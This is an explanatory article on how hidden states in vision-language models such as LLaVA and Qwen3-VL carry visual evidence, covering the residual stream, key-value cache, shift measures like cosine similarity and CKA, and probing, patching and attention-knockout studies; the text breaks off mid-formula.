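# How hidden states shift when multimodal models reason about images, and what the shifts show about visual evidence

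## What is the residual stream, and how does an image enter it?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to read charts, answer questions about photographs and solve geometry problems from diagrams. Most open vision-language models join two networks. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a large language model processes those vectors in the same layers as the words of the question. Many newer models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer and can run to hundreds of words.

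A long chain of thought makes it hard to tell what the answer is based on. The model may start from the picture but end with an answer it would have given from the text alone, and the written reasoning can look the same in both cases. Researchers therefore measure shifts in the hidden states, the vectors the network computes at every layer for every piece of its input. This requires access to the model's weights, so nearly all of the work concerns open models such as LLaVA, Qwen3-VL and Gemma.

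### From picture to answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, is a convenient example because its design is simple and several interpretability studies examine it. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model processes an image and a question. Preprocessing crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. The vision encoder, CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, then computes one vector per patch. Each patch can attend to every other patch inside the encoder, so its vector can already contain information about the rest of the image.

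A small network, the projector, maps each of these vectors into the language model's input space. The first LLaVA used a single linear map, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced with a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. The LLaVA-1.5 projector outputs 576 vectors, called image tokens. Unlike a text token, which comes from a fixed vocabulary, an image token need not match any word, and Neo and colleagues point out that the projector's output has no semantic meaning when decoded through the vocabulary.

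A lookup table converts each token of the question directly into a vector. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the usual order of the input as system prompt, image tokens, then question. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, this sequence passes through 32 layers. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, describes the final step, in which a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and the most probable word becomes the output. The model appends this output to the sequence and repeats the process, generating the chain of thought and the answer one token at a time.

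The number of image tokens varies widely between models. According to *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 use one token for each region of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 1,024 by 768 pixels takes 768 tokens. Gemma 4 uses a fixed budget of between 64 and 1,089 tokens, whatever the image's dimensions.

### What a layer does to a state

Each position in the sequence, whether it holds a patch or a word, has a running vector that every layer adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this vector the residual stream. A hidden state is its value at one position after one layer. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, write the work of a layer as two half-steps:

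$$x_{l+1/2} = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x_l))$$

$$x_{l+1} = x_{l+1/2} + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(x_{l+1/2}))$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$. LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales the copy of the vector that a sublayer receives and leaves the stream itself alone. (Lv and colleagues gloss it as "linear", but in this place the symbol normally means normalisation.)

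Attn is the attention sublayer. It computes a query from the current position and compares it with a key from each position it may attend to. The match scores become weights that sum to one, and the sublayer adds the weighted sum of the corresponding values to the stream. The compact notation doesn't show that these keys and values come from other positions. FFN is the feed-forward sublayer, which transforms each position separately. *The Hidden Life of Tokens* (2025) similarly describes attention as fusing information across positions and the feed-forward sublayers as bringing in knowledge from training.

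Zhang and colleagues stress that attention is the only module through which positions communicate. Visual evidence, the content of the image that determines the correct answer, can therefore reach the answer only if, at some layer, a text position attends to an image position or to another text position that has already attended to one.

In the two equations, each sublayer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the state at any depth equals the original input vector plus everything that earlier sublayers have added. Elhage and colleagues conclude that information persists in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. They saw hints of this, such as feed-forward neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so that they cancel what they read. Their detailed analysis covers text-only toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward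 sublayers. The same sum holds exactly in a vision-language model, but how often large multimodal models delete visual information has to be measured.

In LLaVA-1.5 the image enters the stream once, as the starting vector $x_0$ at 576 positions. Qwen3-VL, following a design called DeepStack, also adds further encoder features to the image-token states after each of the first three layers, so the update has an extra term there. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers depend on the input entry or the later ones. They used 128 photo edits that each changed one object from red to blue, and supplied the edited version through one entry and the original through the other. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, editing the input entry changed 65–74% of answers about the object's colour, and editing the later entries changed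 none. In the original DeepStack model, by contrast, editing the input entry changed 5% of answers and editing the later ones changed 63%.

The later entries in Qwen3-VL still affect accuracy when the input entry is poor. Du and colleagues blurred the image features at both the input entry and the later entries until the two Qwen models each lost 50 percentage points of accuracy on stripe orientation, then restored clean features to the later entries alone. The 32B model regained 48 points, and the 8B model regained 8. Part of any change in hidden states at Qwen3-VL's image positions over the first three layers is therefore new input from the encoder rather than the language model's own computation.

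### Depth, generation time and the cache

The hidden states form a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each position. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) uses the grid's two directions, depth and generation time, as the axes of its study. A layer-to-layer shift is a change up a column, between layers at the same position. A token-to-token shift is a change along a row, between generated tokens at the same layer. Two whole grids can also be compared, such as those from a run with the image and a run without it, and the difference between them is a run-to-run shift.

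The equations above turn one vector into the next along depth, but no such equation applies along generation time. The state at the 51st generated token starts from that token's own entry in the lookup table, not from the state at the 50th, and gets all its information about earlier tokens through attention. A token-to-token shift therefore compares two separate vectors, and some of the difference between them arises because the two tokens are different words.

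The key-value cache links the axes by storing the keys and values of every position at every layer. The model fills it for the whole prompt in one pass (the prefill) before generation starts. Each new token then computes its own query, attends to the stored entries and adds its own key and value. For one token at one layer, the cache takes $2H_{kv}d_hb$ bytes, where $H_{kv}$ is the number of key-value heads, $d_h$ the dimension of each and $b$ the bytes per number. Visual entries can take up most of the cache. When Sammani and Deligiannis deleted them after 50 generated tokens on MVBench, a video benchmark, the cache shrank by about 98%.

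Later tokens get information about the image through the keys and values at the image positions, which each layer computes from the states that enter it. The final layer's output at an image position is not used, because no further layer attends to it and the model predicts the next word from the last position only.

### What causal attention fixes

Language models of this type apply a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The software sets the match score for every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero.

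Suppose now that the image precedes the question. At the input, an image token depends only on the image. At each layer, its attention sublayer draws only on the system prompt and on image tokens up to and including itself, and its feed-forward sublayer draws on nothing else. Its state at every layer therefore depends only on the system prompt and the image. Changing the question does not alter the image-token states, and neither does the chain of thought, which comes later still. Their entries in the cache stay the same throughout generation.

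The model therefore cannot re-encode a diagram based on what it has worked out so far. As it reasons, later tokens form new queries, which can put more or less weight on the image entries. These tokens also attend to earlier text tokens that have already absorbed some visual information. Unless the software evicts the image entries, the thousandth generated token has access to the same ones as the first. So "visual forgetting", the reported decline in reliance on the image as reasoning grows, cannot mean that the image entries themselves decay in such a model.

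Causal order also matters within the image. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) notes that the language model processes patches from left to right and top to bottom, so the first image token can attend to no other image token, while the last can attend to all of them. The encoder's two-way attention reduces this asymmetry because the patches have exchanged information before they reach the language model.

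Some models relax the mask to different degrees. Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions, but not to a question that follows (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*). Gu, Sie and colleagues trained a small gate that deletes 80% of Gemma 3's image tokens after the fifth layer, without any information about the question. The pruned model scored 68.8 on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, against 62.2 for a rival method that ranks image tokens by the attention they receive from the prompt. States that depend only on the image evidently indicate well which patches will matter, although training on chart questions also let the gate learn what such questions are usually about.

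PaliGemma is a true exception. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *PaliGemma*, gave it full attention over the image and prompt together, so that image tokens can "lookahead" at the task. The encoder of T5Gemma 2, which Gu and colleagues also studied, works the same way. In both models the image-token states vary with the question but not with the reasoning, because PaliGemma applies the causal mask to its output and T5Gemma 2 runs its encoder once, before it generates anything. An ordinary causal model can also produce question-dependent image states if the user puts the question before the picture. If a second copy of the image arrived partway through the reasoning, its states could depend on the text so far.

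### Present, used, still needed

Studies of hidden states address three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a state contains visual information, whether the model uses that information for its answer, and whether the model still needs direct access to the image at a given point in its reasoning. If the model still needs the image at some point, then visual information is present and used at that point. But a state can contain visual information that the model doesn't use, and the model can use visual information after it no longer needs direct access to the image.

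Information is present in a hidden state if some method can recover it. *LatentLens* (2026) reports that its decoding method makes about 60–85% of image-token states interpretable across the layers of most models tested. With the older logit lens, which projects a state onto the vocabulary, fewer than 25% are interpretable in the lower layers of the same models. Both methods decode the same states, so failing to find information is weak evidence that it is absent. Finding information also doesn't show that it affects the answer. Even if the final layer's output at an image position described the patch perfectly, it would have no effect on the answer.

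To show that a model uses the information in its image tokens, a researcher has to change the tokens and see whether the output changes. Neo and colleagues took the image tokens that cover one object, plus their immediate neighbours (33 of the 576 on average), and replaced them with an average vector. LLaVA-1.5 then failed to mention the object in 72% of the descriptions that had included it, and gave wrong answers to 87% of the direct questions it had previously answered correctly. These figures were only 5% and 3% when the replaced tokens were instead a few that had unusually large norms, which some researchers think store global features of the image. Neo and colleagues kept only pictures where the model recognised the object but failed to once noise covered it, so the percentages don't measure how much the model relies on images in general.

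Zhang and colleagues block attention between chosen positions without directly editing the hidden states. Their method, attention knockout, sets the attention mask to minus infinity between those positions over a window of layers, for example to stop information passing from all image tokens to all question tokens. They measure the effect as the percentage change in the probability of the original answer, $100(p_2-p_1)/p_1$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities before and after the knockout. A large fall indicates that the answer depended on information passing between those positions in those layers.

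To test whether a model still needs the image after it starts generating, Sammani and Deligiannis let it produce a set number of tokens, then deleted all image entries from the cache at every layer and let it continue. Deletion after 50 tokens lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, from 72.3 to 64.6. On HallusionBench, which asks yes-or-no questions about illusions and misleading images, the score barely changed, from 73.8 to 73.9. The first 50 tokens may already have carried over the information needed for the HallusionBench answers, or the image may have mattered little to those answers from the start. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a comparison run in which the model never receives the image.

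## How is a shift in hidden states measured, and what can the measure hide?

A representation shift is a measured difference between two hidden states. The symbol $h^{r}_{l,t}$ denotes the hidden state after layer $l$ at position $t$ in run $r$. A layer-to-layer shift compares $h^{r}_{l-1,t}$ with $h^{r}_{l,t}$. A token-to-token shift compares $h^{r}_{l,t}$ with the state at a later position, such as $h^{r}_{l,t+1}$. A run-to-run shift compares $h^{a}_{l,t}$ with $h^{b}_{l,t}$, where runs $a$ and $b$ differ in something the researcher chose, such as the image or one word of the question.

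Only a run-to-run shift can isolate the effect of the image. If two runs differ only in the image, then the image causes every difference between their states, apart from numerical noise. A layer-to-layer shift at a text position mixes visual information with grammar, world knowledge and preparation for the next word. A token-to-token shift also includes the difference between two words.

### Comparing two states

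Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two hidden-state vectors, $u$ and $v$, is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Many papers report the cosine distance, $1-\cos(u,v)$, instead. Cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so a state and the same state doubled have a similarity of 1.

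Suppose states have only three dimensions, and a model's state is (10, 1, 0) for a photo of a red car and (10, 0, 1) for the same photo with the car recoloured blue. The dot product is 100 and each vector has length $\sqrt{101}$, so the cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99, and the states look almost identical. But suppose also that nearly all inputs share the 10 in the first dimension, and that the average state over a large dataset is (10, 0, 0). Subtracting this average leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

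Neither figure is the correct one, because the 0.99 mostly reflects a direction that all the states share, and the 0 leaves out how small the remaining parts are compared with the shared part. Whether the difference affects the answer depends on how strongly later layers respond to the second and third dimensions, which no distance between the two states can measure.

Hidden states in real models often point in similar directions, an effect called anisotropy. *Scaling Language-Centric Omnimodal Representation Learning* (2025) estimates it in multimodal models as the average cosine similarity between the representations of random inputs. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) traced it to a few dimensions in four older text models. In one of them, XLNet, random pairs of tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 at layer 11, and one of the 768 dimensions contributed more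 than 99% of it.

Subtracting the average solves the problem only if the large dimension is nearly constant; otherwise, that dimension still dominates the cosine. For example, if the average is (10, 0, 0), the states (12, 1, 0) and (12, 0, 1) have a centred cosine of 0.8, while (12, 1, 0) and (8, 0, 1) have one of −0.8, although the second and third dimensions are the same in both pairs. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from XLNet's final layer, the cosines computed without it explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original cosines. They recommend standardising each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They also set single dimensions to zero and found that those that dominated the cosine did not dominate the model's predictions.

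Vision-language models have the same problem at their image tokens. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) found that ten of 25 open models form "spikes", in which an image token's value in one of a few fixed dimensions reaches at least 1,000 times the typical magnitude. Changing each pixel by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, was enough to create or remove spikes in nine of the ten models, yet 93–100% of yes-or-no answers stayed the same across the models. For one photo in InternVL3.5-14B, the largest such value rose from 204 to 19,628 times the typical magnitude. The raw distance between those two states would be enormous, even though the model answered "cheese" both times.

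When hidden states are averaged over positions, one token with extreme values can distort the measure for a whole input. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged the states of all tokens in a text and found a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, including random ones. The first position caused this and had to be excluded. In text models, the state of such a token points in nearly the same direction for any input, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) shows for Qwen3-4B.

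### Changes across depth

For a layer-to-layer shift, researchers often measure the length of the update. *Process then Retrieve* (2026), a study of the gap between how vision-language models handle images and text, averages it over a set $S$ of positions, separately for image tokens and text tokens:

$$U_S^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\|h_{l,t}-h_{l-1,t}\|_2$$

The same study computes the attention sublayer's share by dividing the length of its output by the summed lengths of the attention and feed-forward outputs. Both figures ignore direction, so they can't distinguish an update that adds the correct colour from an equally long one that adds the wrong colour. If the two sublayers write equal and opposite vectors, attention's share is 50% even though the state has not moved.

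Hidden states also tend to grow longer with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that their average length in the text model LLaMA-3.2-1B rises from 9.26 at the first point measured to 941.86 at the last. As a state grows, an update of the same size changes its direction less. Adding (0, 0, 1) turns the state (10, 1, 0) by 5.7 degrees but turns (100, 10, 0) by 0.6 degrees. The hidden states of neighbouring late layers can therefore have a cosine close to 1 even if each layer adds as large an update as an early layer does.

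One remedy is to divide the update's length by that of the incoming state, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) does. This suits the architecture because layer normalisation rescales the state before each sublayer processes it. Using this measure, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that relative updates in the text model Llama 3.1 70B dropped sharply near the middle layers and stayed much smaller until the last few.

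*Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) splits the update $\Delta$ into a part along the current state $z$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$z+\Delta=(1+\alpha)z+\Delta_{\perp}$$

$\alpha$ measures how much the layer stretches or shrinks the state, and only $\Delta_{\perp}$ points in a new direction. As long as $1+\alpha$ is positive, the tangent of the angle between the old and new states is $\|\Delta_{\perp}\|/((1+\alpha)\|z\|)$, so if $\Delta_{\perp}$ is zero, the cosine is exactly 1 however long the update was. The study found that updates had substantial parallel parts at several depths in two Qwen3 models, so the cosine misses part of the update in practice.

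Plots of states moving through the layers can also mislead, because they show only a few of the dimensions. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, Quemy (2026) studied the small text model Pythia-160M. He rescaled each layer's states to a common size, then chose 16 axes to represent the original 768 dimensions. These axes kept 82.7% of the variance overall but only 12% at the input. Quemy then simulated layers with no curvature, which apply only a matrix and a constant offset. Viewed through the 16 axes, these layers still seemed curved, and a curved model's advantage on them was 88% as large as on the real layers. Most of the apparent bending therefore came from how the states were distributed.

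### Comparing two sets of states

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the states of many inputs at once. Let $X$ hold the states of $n$ inputs at one layer, one row per input, and let $Y$ hold the states of the same inputs at another layer. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced this use of CKA and explain it as a comparison of two tables. One table holds the dot products between every pair of inputs in $X$, and the other holds the dot products between the same pairs in $Y$. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional, so that the same inputs are similar to one another at both layers.

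CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling by design. If a layer swapped the second and third dimensions of every state, CKA would stay at 1, even though the centred state of the red car would turn from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1), giving a cosine of 0 between the two. This invariance is useful for comparing how two layers organise images, but CKA doesn't measure the shift for an individual image. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) points out that shuffling the order of pixels also leaves CKA unchanged, although it destroys the picture's spatial structure. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes replacing the normalised product of the two tables with the distance between them, which preserves differences in scale.

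CKA scores are also inflated when the hidden states have many dimensions and there are few inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of inputs, adding dimensions pushes the estimate towards 1 whatever the true alignment. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions and many interpretability experiments use only a few hundred images, so this bias can affect their results. Researchers can correct for it by repeatedly shuffling which input in $X$ is paired with which in $Y$, recomputing the score each time, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled scores. If they report the best-matching pair of layers, they must also select the best pair in each shuffled run, as in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). Even a corrected score is weak evidence about how a model behaves. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity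 Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) showed that in many cases they could easily change CKA without substantially changing what the models do.

### What the runs must have in common

A shift between two runs is informative only if the runs match in everything except the change under study. In reasoning models, wording is the hardest part to match. If the model generates a separate chain of thought in each run, the token at position 200 may be "angle" in one and "the" in the other, which is enough to make the two states differ. Researchers can avoid this by feeding the same text into both runs, or by reading the state at the end of the prompt, before the model generates anything.

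A token's position also affects the measured shift. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity correlate strongly with a token's absolute position. Removing the picture from a LLaVA-1.5 prompt moves all the later text 576 positions earlier, so replacing it with a blank picture of the same size gives a cleaner comparison, though the blank picture may have effects of its own.

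Even when both are matched, any edit will move the states somewhat. A researcher therefore needs a harmless change as a baseline, such as paraphrasing a caption or moving the picture slightly, and should report how far the shift of interest exceeds it. The distance between the states for two unrelated images gives a useful upper reference.

### A conflicting caption against a reworded one

*When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress* (Zhao, Han and Hovy, 2026) builds such a baseline into a test called S3E (Structured Semantic Stress Evaluation). The model receives an image and two captions, labelled A and B, and must choose the better fit. One caption is accurate. The other may be a version of it with a changed object, attribute, relation or word order, a rewording that keeps its meaning, or a caption from an unrelated item. Each pair appears in both orders, so a model can't appear to understand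 the captions by habitually answering "A".

The test set has 11,522 conflicting captions over 7,838 images. Zhao and colleagues kept only the items where the model rejected the conflicting caption in both orders, 79–85% of the total depending on the model. They measured the cosine distance between the hidden state just before the answer letter and a reference state for the same image and caption order, obtained with an accurate caption. The paper describes this reference caption in two slightly different ways, but the conflicting and reworded conditions share the same reference. The excess is the distance with the conflicting caption minus the distance with the reworded caption.

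| Model | Reworded caption | Conflicting caption | Excess | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.0063 | 0.0254 | 0.0190 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.0651 | 0.1332 | 0.0681 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1362 | 0.2655 | 0.1293 | 2.85 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.0003 | 0.0096 | 0.0093 | 5.45 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.0032 | 0.0413 | 0.0381 | 2.01 |

The excess was positive for at least 99.9% of the items in each of the five models. The baseline matters because rewording alone moved the state about half as far as the conflicting caption did in Qwen3-VL-8B. Raw distances are a poor way to compare models. In the table, Qwen3-VL-8B has by far the largest excess, but Gemma3-4B has the largest excess relative to the variation between items. An unrelated caption moved the state further than the conflicting one in every model except Qwen3-VL-8B.

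Part of the excess may reflect confidence. The model has a clear answer when one caption conflicts with the image but not when both fit, so its hidden state just before the answer letter should differ between the two cases. After Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the margin between the two answers and for word overlap between captions, the effect remained in all five models, but it fell from 0.0381 to 0.0105 in InternVL3-2B. They also chose the layer with the strongest response to conflict in each model, so these numbers are larger than a typical layer would give.

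The picture was the same in every condition, which limits what S3E can show about visual evidence. Changing an object in a caption changes its meaning even without a picture, and that change alone could cause the displacement. Pairing the same captions with an image that matches the altered one would separate the effect of meaning from the effect of a mismatch with the picture. The displacement also does not indicate a fault, since the models answered all of these items correctly. Zhao and colleagues say that it may reflect the model telling the captions apart, and they advise against using it as a measure of reliability.

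### Unchanged answers and changed states

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, changed the picture and kept the question fixed. Their main experiment ran Qwen3-VL-2B on four sets of 3,500 images from SEEDBench, a multiple-choice benchmark. They shifted the pictures by up to 16 pixels, padded, cropped or rescaled them, rotated them by 30 degrees, or printed a phrase such as "Answer is B" on them. The phrase always named an option that the model had not chosen. Shifting changed 6.2% of answers, rotation 12.2% and the printed phrase 19.2%. Random text in the same box changed 6.4%, and an empty box 4.3%, so the phrase's effect came mostly from its meaning. For 37.6% of the images, at least one edit changed the answer.

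The hidden states come from the final layer at the last position before generation, where the wording of the two runs is identical. With the answer options in the prompt, the average cosine similarity to the original state was 0.995 after a shift, 0.976 after rotation and 0.918 after the printed phrase. Without the options, the averages were 0.989, 0.963 and 0.866.

These averages include the trials where the answer changed. For the printed phrase with options listed, the average cosine distance was 0.082, and the answer changed in 19.2% of trials. If the hidden states had not shifted at all in the other trials, those 19.2% would need an average distance of about 0.43 to produce the overall average. That seems unlikely, so some shift probably occurred even where the answer stayed the same, but the averages don't show how much.

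In a less controlled comparison, Wani and colleagues averaged the states of answer tokens that the model generated freely, and divided the drift by the distance between unrelated images. The printed phrase caused a drift of 78% of that distance, compared with 4% for shifting the image and 9% for rotating it. But the wording of the answers could also change, so the 78% includes differences in wording. Its standard deviation across trials was 89 percentage points. For Gemma-3-4B, the printed phrase caused a drift of 18%, slightly below the 20% for rotation.

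Printing "Answer is B" on a photo is hardly a harmless edit, because it adds visual content that bears directly on the question. A model that reads the image well should register it. For Gemma-3-4B, the results at the last position before generation allow a fairer comparison. Without options in the prompt, the cosine distance was 0.013 for the empty box, 0.028 for random text and 0.043 for the phrase. This suggests that about a third of the phrase's drift came from covering part of the picture.

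### Why the size of a shift is not enough

A hidden state can shift a lot without losing visual evidence. A layer may re-encode the car's colour in another direction that later layers can use equally well, or a dimension that hardly affects the answer may spike. A large shift may also mean that the position has gained visual evidence, since a text position should change considerably when it first attends to the image. Even if one position loses its visual information, the image entries in the cache and other text positions may still contain it.

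A small shift is equally ambiguous. The states for the red and blue cars in the example have a cosine of 0.99, and the remaining difference is the only evidence of the colour. If an edit to the picture barely moves a state, the model may have correctly ignored an irrelevant change, or it may not be using that part of the picture at all. Two consecutive reasoning tokens can also have similar states because neither contains any visual information. To decide between these explanations, researchers have to find out what the states contain and what happens when they alter those states.

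### Reading a state

A linear probe tests whether a state contains information about a property. To probe for the colour of a car, a researcher runs the model on many labelled photos and saves the state $h$ at a fixed layer and position. The researcher then fits a classifier, $\hat{y}=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, on the states from some of the photos and tests it on the rest, without changing the model's weights. High accuracy on new photos shows that the information is present in a form that can be recovered with a weighted sum.

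A linear probe can predict a property from a weighted sum of the hidden state's values even if the model doesn't use that sum. The probe may also succeed without visual information, because the word "banana" in a question is enough to predict yellow. The test therefore needs to pair the same questions with different pictures. A second probe on runs without the image gives a baseline for how well the text alone predicts the property. If a probe fails, the state may still encode the property nonlinearly, or the researcher may have had too few examples to find it.

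The logit lens needs no training. It takes the state after an intermediate layer, applies the model's final normalisation and multiplies the result by the matrix $W_U$ that normally produces the next-word scores:

$$p_l=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_l))$$

If "red" has the highest probability at layer 20 and "yellow" at layer 30, the researcher can see that the favoured word changed between those layers. But the model normally applies this matrix only after its last layer, and intermediate states may encode information in directions that the matrix does not translate into sensible words. *LatentLens* supports this explanation, since its method made many more image-token states interpretable. A readable word, like an accurate probe, doesn't show that the model uses the information.

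### Changing a state or a route

Activation patching tests whether a state affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on the red car and saves its states, then runs the same question on the blue car. During the second run, the saved state replaces the original at one layer and position, and the model computes all later layers as usual. A common score is the fraction of the difference that the patch restores:

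$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{blue}}}{m_{\text{red}}-m_{\text{blue}}}$$

Here $m$ is the score for "red" minus the score for "blue" in each run. A value near 1 means the patched state was enough to produce the red-car answer in that setting, and a value near 0 means it had little effect.

The patch carries over everything that differs between the runs, so the two pictures should differ only in the property of interest. A score near 0 does not rule out that the model uses the patched information, because other positions may hold copies of it. A patched run also combines states from two pictures in a way that may never occur in normal use, and this combination can produce effects of its own.

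Patching can also show where a difference between two models begins. Ngnawé and colleagues took the text-only language models underlying existing vision-language models and fed them the same image vectors that the vision-language models receive as input. The text-only models did not form a spike at the expected image token. They did form one on most of the images when the researchers patched in the vision-language model's state from just before the layer that writes the spike. The text-only models could therefore already write the spike, and visual training had changed the layers before it.

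Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions, so it tests a route instead of a state. When Zhang and colleagues used it, a large fall in the answer's probability indicated that the answer depended on the blocked route. Blocking attention to the image at every layer, for all tokens generated after a certain point, tests whether the model still needs direct access to the image. Deleting the image entries from the cache is a similar test. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the information may have passed in an earlier layer or may reach the answer through text tokens that already contain it.

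A large effect can have a second cause. Attention weights sum to one, so when a knockout sets some of them to zero, the rest grow and the position takes in more from elsewhere. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this when they blocked image tokens that were about to spike from attending to an early text token. The block suppressed the spike on 75–100% of images in nearly all the models that spike. The attention shifted to other image tokens, whose value vectors were 1.9 to 6.5 times as large as the text token's, and their contribution overwrote the state before it reached the layer that writes the spike. A fall in accuracy after a knockout may likewise come from the added content as well as the lost information.

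## What happens to visual information between the first layer and the last?

The model produces each token in a single forward pass through all its layers, and attention knockout is the most direct way to trace visual information during that pass. Zhang and colleagues applied it to four LLaVA models, using six kinds of question from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs with annotated objects. The questions range from choosing an attribute ("What was used to make the door, wood or metal?") to answering a yes-or-no logic question ("Are there either women or men that are running?"). The team collected about 920 questions of each kind, analysed only those that the model answered correctly, and blocked each attention route across nine neighbouring layers at a time.

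### From image to question to answer

The main results come from LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. When question tokens could not attend to image tokens in the earliest layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by about 60% on average. Blocking this attention in slightly later layers had a smaller effect, but the effect grew again around layer 10, where the probability fell by about 21% on average for four of the six question types and by less for comparisons and logical questions. These locations are approximate because each result comes from blocking nine layers at once. The result plotted at layer 10, for example, comes from blocking roughly layers 6 to 14.

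The middle layers then pass information from the question to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. Blocking this transfer cut the answer's probability by up to about 30%. Blocking the last position from attending to the image had almost no effect, apart from a slight one on questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?" For short answers like these, the image therefore affects the output mainly through the question tokens.

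To find out what the two transfers contain, Zhang and colleagues separated the patches that show the objects in the question from the rest of the picture. Blocking the rest of the picture caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the later one. They conclude that the question tokens receive general information about the scene before details of the relevant objects. When the object is small, the rest of the picture contains many more patches, which could explain part of the early effect. It can't explain the later effect, because blocking the smaller set of patches caused the larger drop there.

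They also applied the logit lens at the last position. Around the middle layers, the probability of the lowercase answer rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the kind of question. It then fell to almost zero as the capitalised form became more probable. A large shift in a late layer can therefore come from changing "up" to "Up", with no change in the visual evidence behind the answer.

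Linear probes, which show what information is present at each layer, suggest a similar order to the one in which the knockouts show the model using it. Researchers trained a classifier at each layer of LLaVA-1.5, a later LLaVA model built on Llama 3, and Qwen2-VL to predict fine visual categories, such as dog breeds, while the model processed one fixed question. They then tested the same classifiers on questions that were reworded, named a different concept so that the correct answer flipped, or asked for the answer in another format. If a classifier fails after one of these changes, the states at its layer depend on what changed. The early layers mostly handled visual content, the middle layers combined it with the wording and meaning of the question, and the last layers prepared the output. This order held in all three models, but the number of layers in each stage varied with the underlying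 language model.

### Splitting the information into four parts

Neither method measures how much of the information about the answer sits in the image tokens and how much in the question tokens. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure this with partial information decomposition. The method starts from mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Learning the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is worth one bit. If $X_V$ stands for the image states, $X_L$ for the question states and $Y$ for the answer, the decomposition is

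$$I(X_V,X_L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either set of states provides on its own. $U_V$ is available only from the image states, and $U_L$ only from the question states. $S$, the synergy, is available only from both together.

Suppose half of a set of photos show a red car and half show a blue one, and each photo is equally likely to be paired with the question "Is the car red?" or "Is the car blue?" Given only the photo or only the question, yes and no are equally likely answers. The photo and question together determine the answer, so the one bit of information they provide about it is entirely synergy.

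Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which makes these quantities very hard to estimate directly. Wu and colleagues simplify the problem in steps. At each layer they average the states of all image tokens into one vector and those of all question tokens into another. Principal component analysis then reduces each vector to the directions that retain 95% of its variance. A normalising flow, which is an invertible neural network, reshapes the values until they roughly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For Gaussian variables $A$ and $B$ with correlation $\rho$, mutual information has a simple formula:

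$$I(A;B)=-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$$

The four parts follow from three such values, namely the information in the image states, in the question states and in both:

$$R=\min\{I(X_L;Y),\,I(X_V;Y)\}$$

$$U_L=I(X_L;Y)-R,\qquad U_V=I(X_V;Y)-R$$

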